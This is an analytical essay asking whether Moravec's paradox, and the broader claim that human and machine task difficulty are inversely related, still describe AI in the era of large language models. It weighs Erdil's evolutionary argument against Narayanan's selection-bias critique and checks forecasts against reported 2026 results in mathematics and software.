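# Does the inverse relation between human and machine task difficulty survive large language models?

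## Moravec's observation and how difficulty is measured

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers do well at many things people find hard, such as chess and calculus, and badly at things people do without thinking, such as crossing a cluttered room. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. AI researchers now often make the broader claim that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines, and vice versa. This broader claim is the inverse relation, and the question is whether it still describes AI now that the leading systems are large language models.

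The answer matters because the inverse relation, if it held, would predict which abilities AI will gain next. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that one would only have to look at how hard each ability is for people, and that machines would take over scientific research before they folded clothes. Narayanan rejects the relation and objects that nobody has ever tested it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used a version of it to predict that mathematics, software engineering and parts of senior management will be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people use Moravec's name for several different claims and because there are at least half a dozen ways to measure how hard a task is.

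### What Moravec was looking at

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers, about as well and as fast as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers, and the best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. The gap remained two decades later, when Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but the best robot for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable.

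The contrast appeared even within a single robot. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), Moravec describes Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI operated around 1970. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, stored each action with the conditions it required and the changes it caused, and chained actions into a plan. In its most impressive performance, completed only piecemeal, the robot found a block on a platform, pushed a wedge against the platform to make a ramp, drove up and pushed the block off. Moravec still considered STRIPS unmatched in 1984. But Shakey's vision system needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, and it worked only among clean walls and a few large, smooth objects.

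Part of that hour was due to neglect, because Shakey's creators cared about logic and left seeing and motor control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates, who wrote inefficient vision code. But the Stanford Cart, a robot from the same period whose builders put perception first, was hardly faster. It moved a metre at a time, computed for about 15 minutes before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room, which was as long as its batteries lasted.

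Others in the field noticed the same thing. Marvin Minsky, who worked on block-stacking robots at MIT, gave dates in *Uncommon Sense*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. A program could solve hard logic problems in 1956 and another could do college calculus in 1961, but no robot could arrange children's blocks into towers until the 1970s. Neither early program contained more than about a hundred facts, while the block-builder took several years and hundreds of small programs, as Minsky recounts in *Easy Things Are Hard*, from the same book. Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, later remarked that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", which left out telling a cup from a chair. Moravec's own explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving,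 but very little time to improve abstract thought.

Minsky drew the line between easy and hard tasks in a slightly different place than Moravec did in 1988. He contrasted expertise with common sense, which includes a good deal of reasoning. Moravec also came to put common sense on the hard side, and in 1991 he gave the example of a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. So the border between the two categories was never very sharp, and a system that talks sensibly about bicycles could count as evidence for or against the paradox, depending on where one puts common sense.

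All three men were writing about programs whose rules people had worked out by hand. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text on an enormous body of writing, then train it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Nobody gives such a model a list of rules for calculus, so what was easy for a 1961 program may not be easy for it.

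### Three claims under one name

In the strict sense, Moravec's paradox is the claim that reasoning tasks, as a group, are easier for machines than tasks of perception and movement. This version is closest to Moravec's sentence, and it does not cover whether a hard proof is easier for a machine than an easy one.

The inverse relation is a broader claim that human and machine difficulty are negatively correlated across all tasks. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) attributes a similar claim to Moravec, that tasks easy for humans could be extremely hard for machines "and vice versa", and applies it to language models, rather than robots, that solve difficult mathematics and then fail easy questions. The word "could" makes this version much weaker than it sounds. Unless tasks have exactly the same order of difficulty for humans and machines, at least one pair will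 be reversed, so a collection of surprising failures cannot establish a negative correlation.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human competence to a landscape to illustrate a claim about the order in which machines match human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Computing power is a flood that rises slowly over this landscape. In 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

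One of these claims can be false while another is true. If robots learned tomorrow to see and move as well as computers reason, the claim about categories would be false of current machines, but it would still be true that reasoning arrived first.

Real data can also contain striking reversals without any negative correlation. *CogToM* (2026), a test of theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people see, believe and want), compares language models' average accuracy on each type of task with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. The two figures were close on most types. In one cluster, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged only 30% to 80%, and the paper cites Moravec's paradox to describe it. This cluster is unusual, but across all the task types, models tended to score higher where the experts agreed more. Expert agreement is also an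 imperfect measure of difficulty, as the paper acknowledges, because experts disagree about ambiguous questions as well as hard ones.

### What counts as difficult

Here are the usual measures, with a single task run through all of them: multiplying two ten-digit numbers.

| Measure | What it records | Ten-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| *For people* | | |
| Failure rate | Share of people who get it wrong | Close to 100% in the head, far lower on paper |
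| Time | How long a competent person takes | Minutes on paper: 100 single-digit products, then a long sum |
| Training | Years of learning required | A few years of primary school |
| Spread | Gap between the median person and the best | Very wide in the head, narrow on paper |
| Felt effort | How taxing the task seems | High |
| *For machines* | | |
| Failure rate | Share of attempts or systems that fail | Practically zero for a calculator |
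| Date of first competence | When a machine first did it well | The 1950s, according to Erdil |
| Cost | Computing power or money per success | Next to nothing |

If difficulty is measured by how often people fail when working in their heads, this task is among the hardest one could set a person, and it is a clear example of the inverse relation. But it requires much less training than reading an X-ray or drafting a contract, so measured by years of training it is easy for people as well as machines, and counts against the relation.

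Felt effort and failure rate can also rank simpler tasks differently. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kind of dull, effortful chores that economists often give volunteers to study motivation. The models scored 100% on addition, which the economics literature treats as mentally demanding, and 94.1% on decoding letters. They did poorly at counting zeros, a less demanding chore that depends on visual search. This looks like an inversion if difficulty is measured by felt effort, but a ranking by failure rate might well put addition among the easy tasks, because most adults who find a column of sums tiring still get the sums right. The models also struggled with Sudoku, which plenty of people find hard.

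One way to measure a task's difficulty is by how long it takes human experts. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured this way, that it should complete half the time. Erdil instead looks at the spread in human performance. He argues that people call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the median person, which is why chess looks harder than walking. He proposes that the wider this gap is among people with equal training time, the earlier AI will automate the task. He offers this as one signal among many, and he starts from the view that human difficulty correlates with machine difficulty only weakly at best.

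The measures for machines also have problems. The date when a machine first becomes competent at a task depends on where one sets the bar. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which was running at IBM by 1958, was good enough to beat the Connecticut champion Robert Nealey, but no program consistently beat the human world champion until Chinook began to in 1994. The date also depends on how much people wanted the result. According to Moravec, the computers available to most AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Chess was the main exception because its prestige attracted computer companies willing to donate time on their best machines, which partly explains why programs reached grandmaster level early.

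Moravec himself measured difficulty by the amount of computation a task requires. By his estimate, a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one motion in an image. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions per second to match it. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Using this kind of estimate, he concluded in 1991 that an average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. This scale is appealing because it measures degrees of difficulty instead of sorting tasks into two groups, as the two-category claim does. The numbers are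 uncertain, however. His 1991 estimate for the whole brain was one-tenth of his 1998 estimate, and the method assumes that every part of the brain does the same amount of computing per unit of volume.

A claim about machine difficulty means little unless it specifies the system and the tools it may use. A pocket calculator and a language model that has to write out every digit may fail at different rates on the same multiplication, and the difficulty changes again if the model can use a calculator.

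### Comparing two orderings

Once there is a measure for each side, one can rank the tasks from easiest to hardest for people, rank them again for machines, and ask how well the two orderings agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this. For n tasks without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have little to do with each other.

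If five tasks, A to E, have difficulty ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for people and 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 for machines, the differences are −3, −3, 0, 3 and 3. Their squares add up to 36, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. That is a strong inverse relation, but with only five tasks, randomly shuffling the machine ranks would give −0.8 or lower about one time in fifteen.

Suppose the machine ranks give the order in which machines acquire the abilities. The inverse relation predicts E, D, C, B, A, and the actual order is D, E, C, A, B. The prediction is roughly right, but it is wrong about which ability comes first and which comes last. Someone who wants to know what AI will do next year is usually asking about abilities that are adjacent in the order, and even a strong correlation helps least with those.

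The same arithmetic shows that the claim about categories is separate from the claim about correlation. Suppose a sample has five perceptual tasks and five reasoning tasks. Every perceptual task is easier for people than every reasoning task, and the reverse is true for machines, as Moravec's paradox requires. Within each category, the order of difficulty is the same for people and machines. Then every d is 5 or −5, and ρ is about −0.52. If the sample instead has one perceptual task and nine reasoning tasks, under the same assumptions, ρ is about +0.45. The paradox holds in both cases, but the sign of the correlation depends on which tasks are in the sample.

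Failure rates have a further weakness, which is that they depend on who sat the test. A question that 60% of mathematics olympiad contestants get wrong is much harder than one that 60% of schoolchildren get wrong. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version of the model,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

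Here P(correct) is the probability that a given test-taker answers a given question correctly, exp is the exponential function, θ is the test-taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half. The question's discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance climbs as ability passes difficulty. With a = 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. To fit the model, a computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable.

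The natural way to test the inverse relation is to fit the model twice, once to people's answers and once to those of AI systems. Each question then has two values of b, and the rank correlation between the two sets of values measures how closely the orderings agree. Pooling all the answers into one fit would be a mistake, because it would give each question the same difficulty for people and machines and so assume that the orderings agree. A real inversion would show up only as a poor fit. Even separate fits assume that one number can sum up a test-taker's ability, which is doubtful for a system that adds perfectly but cannot count zeros.

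## The view that evolution makes old skills hard for machines

Moravec argued that his paradox arises because natural selection has had far longer to work on seeing and moving than on abstract thought. This explanation is more about people than programs, so it might apply to language models as well as to the software of 1988. A machine that has to match people must meet a high standard when moving through a cluttered room and a low one when playing chess, whether a programmer wrote its rules by hand or it learned from text.

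In *Mind Children*, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". In 1991 he illustrated how thin it is by comparing calculations of pi by hand and by computer. William Shanks spent several years working out 707 digits by hand, the longest unaided calculation of pi, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing.

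In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) also explained why such work tires people. A clerk adding up figures recognises the symbols much as a gatherer recognised berries, and has to ignore the smell of the ink, the noise down the hall and family worries. Most of the effort goes into suppressing mental activity irrelevant to the sum. Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator added better with a few cogwheels because it had no such activity to interfere with the calculation.

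Researchers still rely on this explanation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses it to argue that human intelligence looks general only because people define generality by what they can do themselves. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds it into a model of economic growth. In the model, workers keep a fixed share of income, rather than none, if certain physical tasks are essential to the economy and automating them takes enough computation.

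### Erdil's argument from the genome

Erdil gives the most detailed modern version of this view. He thinks a skill's age alone cannot explain why it is hard for machines, and he bases his version on a comparison between the brain and a neural network.

Erdil begins with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes. At two bits per base pair it is closer to 750, but either figure is more than 100,000 times too small. So evolution can't have stored a list of connection strengths in the genome. On this view, the genome can only specify the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and each person acquires the rest from experience.

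Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates that this learning takes about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. A synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole brain. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so the total is between 10²³ and 10²⁵. Erdil notes that the training of leading AI systems passed 10²⁴ operations around 2023, and he thinks these systems also learn from much more data than a person does.

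Erdil argues that one system can outperform another only through more computation, more data or better algorithms. If AI has at least as much computation and data as people and still performs worse, the brain must have better algorithms. The brain doesn't have better algorithms for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to lie in skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too recent.

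The arithmetic about the genome is sound. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) makes a similar calculation and finds an even larger shortfall. But Zador, a neuroscientist, argues that the genome holds compact rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules produce particular skills as well as a general ability to learn. He therefore does not conclude that animals have to learn most of what they know. A colt walks within hours of birth, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow.

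Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed that this kind of compression can work in artificial networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits, and it reached 98% accuracy. A second network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, served as the genome and predicted the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joined. The researchers trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to it, rebuilt the large one from the small one's predictions, and repeated the cycle. The final rebuilt network read 94% of digits correctly before any further training, although its genome was 322 times smaller than the network. With colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training and 10% by chance.

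A real genome would have to compress the brain far more than this, so the experiment shows only that a small genome can, in principle, pass on knowledge. The inherited knowledge was also narrow. When the team retrained the digit network to recognise clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch.

If Zador is right, Erdil's comparison leaves out most of the training. A person's first 30 years of experience would add to what natural selection had already built into the brain over many generations, and machines would have far less data for the old skills in particular. The prediction that old skills arrive late would still hold, and it would be closer to Moravec's wording, since he wrote of "a billion years of experience" encoded in the brain. But the explanation would not require the brain to have a better learning algorithm, and robots might lack only enough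 experience.

The claim about data may well also be wrong for perception and movement, the skills Erdil most wants to explain. AI systems train on far more words than anyone reads, but Moravec estimated that the eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Even at one megabyte a second, that comes to a petabyte over a billion seconds. Fortune (2026) reported that robotics has no equivalent of the internet, no huge record of physical interactions to learn from. If machines are short of data for these skills, their failures are poor evidence that the brain's algorithms are better.

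Erdil's argument also assumes that evolution could keep improving these skills, instead of finding the best design early. His evidence for this is that current AI does badly at them. This is close to circular, because the argument is supposed to explain that weakness. Erdil grants that the evidence isn't decisive.

Erdil revised Moravec's argument because of communication. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil argues that selection did little to improve communication before human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly. That seems doubtful as a general rule. Courtship rituals, which Zador lists among complex innate behaviours, are a form of communication, and an animal's chance of mating can depend on them. Bandwidth is also an odd test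 of communication, since sending data quickly is a different skill from working out what someone means.

The reply illustrates a wider problem, which is that nobody can directly measure how much selection has acted on a skill. Whenever machines turn out to be good at an old skill, one can say afterwards that selection must have acted on it only weakly. Erdil therefore needs independent evidence that evolution has tuned a skill, and he looks for it in the differences between people.

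### What differences between people reveal

Erdil uses the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, as a proxy for how much evolution has tuned a skill. He reasons that where selection has been strong for a long time, nearly everyone ends up close to the best available design. No one inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, he writes, but some people could easily be ten times as productive in mathematics for genetic reasons. A wide gap therefore suggests that evolution has done little to tune the skill and that machines will take it over early.

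This would also explain why Moravec's observation feels like a paradox, since people assume a task is easy when they differ little in their skill at it. Moravec made much the same point in 1991, writing that people overlook their skill at perception because everyone shares it. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* describes the same habit in psychology, where researchers often equate a task's difficulty for people with its complexity.

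In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Erdil's essay, Stuart Buck objected that walking and talking may seem easy only because nobody remembers learning them, and that physical skill varies enormously, as Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players show. Another commenter replied that those sports are new and that walking and running are the fair comparison. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. But 4.5 times as much thinking time would not help an ordinary person beat the best chess players. This is a reasonable defence of the idea, but it can't show which gap is wider, because finishing times and games won have no common scale.

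Evolutionary biology supports the proxy less than one might expect. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection implies that selection uses up inherited variation in fitness, because the best gene variants spread until the whole population has them. Some evidence is consistent with this. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* cites a study of wild female red deer in which heritability, the share of the variation among individuals that comes from inherited genes, was zero for longevity and number of offspring. It was much higher for leg and jaw length, which probably matter less for reproduction.

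Heritability is a share of the total variation, however, and Erdil's proxy is about how many times better the best are than the median. The genetic coefficient of variation is closer to what he needs. It expresses the inherited spread as a percentage of the average:

CV_A = h × CV

where CV is the total spread as a percentage of the average and h is the square root of heritability. Suppose leg length has a total spread of 5% and a heritability of 0.5, while number of offspring has a spread of 60% and a heritability of 0.1. The inherited spread is then about 3.5% for legs and 19% for offspring. The trait under stronger selection has the lower heritability but the larger inherited differences.

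The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is typical. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, traits closely tied to fitness usually have lower heritability but a higher genetic coefficient of variation than traits of bodily form, and biologists still can't adequately explain the amount of variation that remains. *Low interspecific variation and no phylogenetic signal in additive genetic variance* cites a study that found substantial inherited variation in fitness itself across 19 wild bird and mammal populations. None of this research measured skills such as walking or algebra, so the proxy could still work for them, but it can't rest on a general rule that strong selection leaves individuals nearly equal.

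The proxy also conflicts with one of Erdil's own forecasts. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study in which 20 American surgeons each submitted a video of a gastric bypass operation, and at least ten peers rated each video. Patients of the higher-rated surgeons had fewer complications and were less likely to die. This suggests that surgeons differ a good deal in skill even after long training, so by the proxy surgery should be automated early. Erdil expects it to be automated late because it requires dexterity. He may well be right, but that forecast relies on sorting tasks into physical and mental, as Moravec did, rather than on how much people differ in skill.

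### Whether reasoning stands on its own

Moravec and Erdil both treat abstract reasoning as something a machine could have without the older skills, but Narayanan doubts this. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he speculates that reasoning, though new, builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning to learn. He argues more firmly that the early reasoning programs succeeded only in closed domains, such as chess, where the rules are complete. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which, according to the paradox, is hard for machines.

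Brain research supports what he says about people. *From Action to Cognition* describes how learning to read gradually takes over areas in the left half of the brain that respond to faces. Mental arithmetic appears to draw on the brain's control of eye movements. Subtracting biases people towards responses on the left and adding towards responses on the right, and *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* reports that these shifts involve the network that tracks space during eye movements. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* argues more generally that every cultural invention must reuse brain areas that first served another function, since evolution had no time to provide new ones.

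These findings describe how people reason, and they would count against Moravec only if machines needed the same foundations. A calculator, for example, can subtract without vision. Moravec's own view was mixed. He thought cogwheels were enough for arithmetic, but he also thought that people's deep ability to see shapes and symmetries guides their proofs in geometry, and that truly creative work depends more on such deep processes than on explicit procedure.

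In 2000 he predicted that reasoning programs would continue to lack broad verbal common sense, and that human-level machines would come mainly from work on robots that perceive and move. A group of neuroscientists and AI researchers took a similar view in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, which quotes Moravec's explanation with approval. It concludes that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching the perception and movement of animals, after which human-level intelligence would be a considerably smaller step. Erdil starts from the same evolutionary history but expects the opposite order, with machines doing research mathematics before they can work as competent plumbers. The history alone does not settle which view is right. That depends on whether machines can reason well before they can see and move well, which has been tested most clearly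 in mathematics.

### How Erdil's forecasts have fared

In forecasts published on 27 December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work relatively early, at least in part: the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He did not put jobs in this later group just because people do them in person, and he noted that teachers and pharmacists do little that demands complex perception or movement.

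Mathematics is a clear success. When Epoch AI, the research group that published Erdil's essay, launched the very hard Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The same month, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.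 Alpöge also announced that day that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

People still contributed to this work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in an easier version of the problem and steered it towards a version where two approaches might be combined, while Claude supplied a key idea near the end. But these results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines must master an animal's skills before they can reason at a high level. A weaker form of Narayanan's objection remains possible. Language models learn from text by people who could see and move,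 and may have picked up some of the older foundations of reasoning that way. A formal proof is also a closed domain in his sense, because a computer can check every step. Success there therefore does not show that AI can replace a lawyer or run a whole research programme.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude and is probably an unusually heavy user, and its engineers still direct and review the work. Even so, the forecast was right about writing code, but not yet about the whole job of software engineering.

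Erdil deserves somewhat less credit for the forecast about art. Erdil's March 2025 essay already lists image generation among well-known AI capabilities, so for pictures the forecast largely described the present. The list also includes programming and mathematics. Someone with no theory of evolution could have made all three predictions from what AI was getting better at in late 2024. The forecast also covered novels and music, though, and a machine that can produce a picture on request has not necessarily taken over an artist's work.

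The evidence on management is thin. Erdil expected AI to make senior managers much more productive but not to replace them, partly for social and legal reasons. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, mentions an Anthropic experiment with an autonomous online merchant, with mediocre results and some promising signs. Schaal also describes a randomised trial from 2023 in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got business advice from GPT-4 over WhatsApp. Revenue and profits rose by 0.20 standard deviations for those who had been doing well and fell by 0.11 for those who had been doing badly. Both trials used models now well out of date, and running a small business is only loosely comparable to leading a large company.

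Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons still do their own work, so the late forecasts have held so far.

Schaal's index shows what Erdil's theory implies for the whole labour market. Three language models scored more than 19,000 job tasks from a US government database on four factors taken from the theory. Management, science and technical jobs came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. These results cannot show whether the theory is true, because the instructions to the models explained it and included worked examples, one of which gave plumbing repairs the lowest score on one of the factors.

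Even where Erdil was right, evolution may not be the reason. AI may instead learn fastest where training data is plentiful, or where a computer can check the results. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Work | Little evolutionary tuning | Plentiful data | Checkable answers | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early | Later, since Erdil saw a shortage of good data | Early | AI helps prove famous conjectures |
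| Software | Early | Early | Early | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code |
| Digital art | Early | Early | Late, since quality is a matter of taste | Early for pictures |
| Remote management | Early | Late, since Erdil expected a severe shortage | Late, since results take years | Unclear |
| Car repair, plumbing, surgery | Late | Late | Late, since each attempt needs a real car, pipe or patient | People still do it |

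All three explanations make the same predictions about software and the manual trades, so those cases cannot show which is right. Plentiful data alone does not easily explain the results in mathematics, nor do checkable answers alone easily explain those in art. Evolution explains both with a single cause, which counts in its favour, although the other two causes together explain them just as well. Management is the one kind of work where the evolutionary prediction differs from both of the others. If AI greatly improves the running of large companies before it has much data on the job or any quick way to check decisions, that would be the best evidence yet for Erdil's view.

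## The view that the inverse relation was never a law

Evolutionary explanations assume there is a pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan argued that the pattern may come only from the tasks people choose to talk about. He also argued from the history of computer vision, and from the difference between games and open-ended work, that Moravec's paradox predicts very little.

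### How choosing examples creates a correlation

Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups, by whether people find them easy or hard and whether AI does.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Telling how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts, building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) |

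He argues that AI researchers are interested only in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Programmers solve thousands of tasks every day that are easy for both, and nobody remarks on them. Problems that are hard for both get little serious attention because there is almost no progress to report. Soccer is a good test of AI because people show that the skill is possible, and companies invest heavily in web search because it saves people so much work. A plot of only tasks like these will show a strong negative correlation between human and machine difficulty.

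Popular accounts of the paradox choose examples that fit it. An explainer by CodeSOTA plots human difficulty against AI difficulty, and all its examples fall in two opposite corners, with tasks such as folding a towel and walking down stairs in one and proving a theorem and playing optimal chess in the other. It counts telling whether someone is lying as easy for people, although people in experiments do only slightly better than chance.

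A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose human difficulty H and machine difficulty M are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their true correlation is zero. Suppose we then keep only the tasks that are above one half on one measure and below it on the other.

1. Half the kept tasks have a high H and half a low one, so H is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The same goes for M.
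2. In each group one measure averages 3/4 and the other 1/4, and the two are independent within the group, so the mean of H × M is 3/16. The covariance is 3/16 − (1/2 × 1/2) = −1/16.
3. The correlation is (−1/16) ÷ (1/12) = −0.75.

With selection this strict, the kept tasks have the same correlation whatever the true correlation is. If 80% of all tasks were in the two matching groups, with difficulties again spread evenly within each group, the true correlation would be +0.45, but the kept tasks would still give −0.75. Milder selection also distorts the correlation. If H and M are independent and people mention a matching task one-fifth as often as a mismatched one, the mentioned tasks have a correlation of −0.5.

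The calculation also suggests a way to detect the problem, because the correlation is zero within each of the two kept groups. If the inverse relation were real, it should also hold within a group, so that among the tasks people find easy, the easiest would give machines the most trouble. A list of striking contrasts can't be used to test this.

Narayanan's account of what researchers ignore is too sweeping, however, and his selection argument describes the stories people tell about AI better than it describes AI research. Mathematicians and AI companies worked on the Riemann hypothesis while it was still hard for both people and machines, and that work led to Alpöge and Claude's proof in November 2026. Some of the best-known AI tests also consist of questions that are hard for both. Narayanan also puts "NP-complete" problems in this group. Computer scientists know no method that solves such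 problems quickly in every case, but this concerns the worst cases as problems grow. Sudoku on boards of unlimited size is NP-complete, yet an ordinary program solves the newspaper version in an instant.

A related argument is that selective memory, rather than research interests, makes the relation look inverse. People remember results that surprise them, and nobody is surprised that a computer can add single digits or draw simple shapes, or that geopolitical forecasting is hard for both people and machines. On this view, human and machine difficulty are only weakly correlated, and people mistake this for a negative correlation. Erdil, who otherwise defends Moravec, starts from a similar position.

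In an online discussion of the memory argument, the essayist Gwern Branwen agreed that the broader claim does harm, because it leads people to assume that humans and machines will always complement each other, but thought that Moravec's original claim still held. Gwern said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved machine perception, but that computer vision still fell short of a person's instant understanding of an image. Closing that gap, in Gwern's view, was still too expensive for many uses, such as self-driving cars. Driverless cars now carry passengers on public roads, so that example is out of date. The two positions are compatible, because a gap in perception does not require a negative correlation across all tasks.

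### What a fair sample of tasks would be

The inverse relation could still exist, even though the selection argument shows that anecdotes cannot establish it. If every task were in one of the mismatched groups, the true correlation would be −0.75 and people's examples would look the same as they do now. Narayanan calls the paradox "neither true nor useful" in his subtitle, but he can't know that it is false if nobody has tested it.

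A fair test needs a list of tasks compiled without regard to what machines find hard, and a rule for counting them, because there is no limit to the number of trivial tasks. Adding an equal number of tasks that have zero difficulty for both people and machines to the kept tasks from the calculation changes the correlation from −0.75 to +0.3. So there is no single correlation "across all tasks", because the value depends on the list.

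Lists of what people do at work are an obvious place to look for an inverse relation. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes about 19,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations. It leaves out skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a friend, and work that machines took over long ago, such as calculating tables of logarithms by hand. Those are mismatched tasks, so leaving them out makes an inverse relation harder to find. O*NET also leaves out things that nobody can do, which makes an inverse relation easier to find.

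AI tests fall far short of even this imperfect standard. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched examples from 43 tests of AI agents to O*NET's categories. Most of the examples were in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for 1.4% of the examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, accounted for 0.3%. This supports Narayanan's suspicion that researchers choose their tasks selectively, but Wang and colleagues give a different reason, which is that researchers favour tasks that are easy to specify and whose results are easy to check.

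Some test designers reject representative sampling. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general test around O*NET or shares of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields. Their test covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it can't show how human and machine difficulty are related in general. Even GDPval, OpenAI's test based on 44 occupations, covers "predominantly digital" jobs and is far from representative of American workers, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out.

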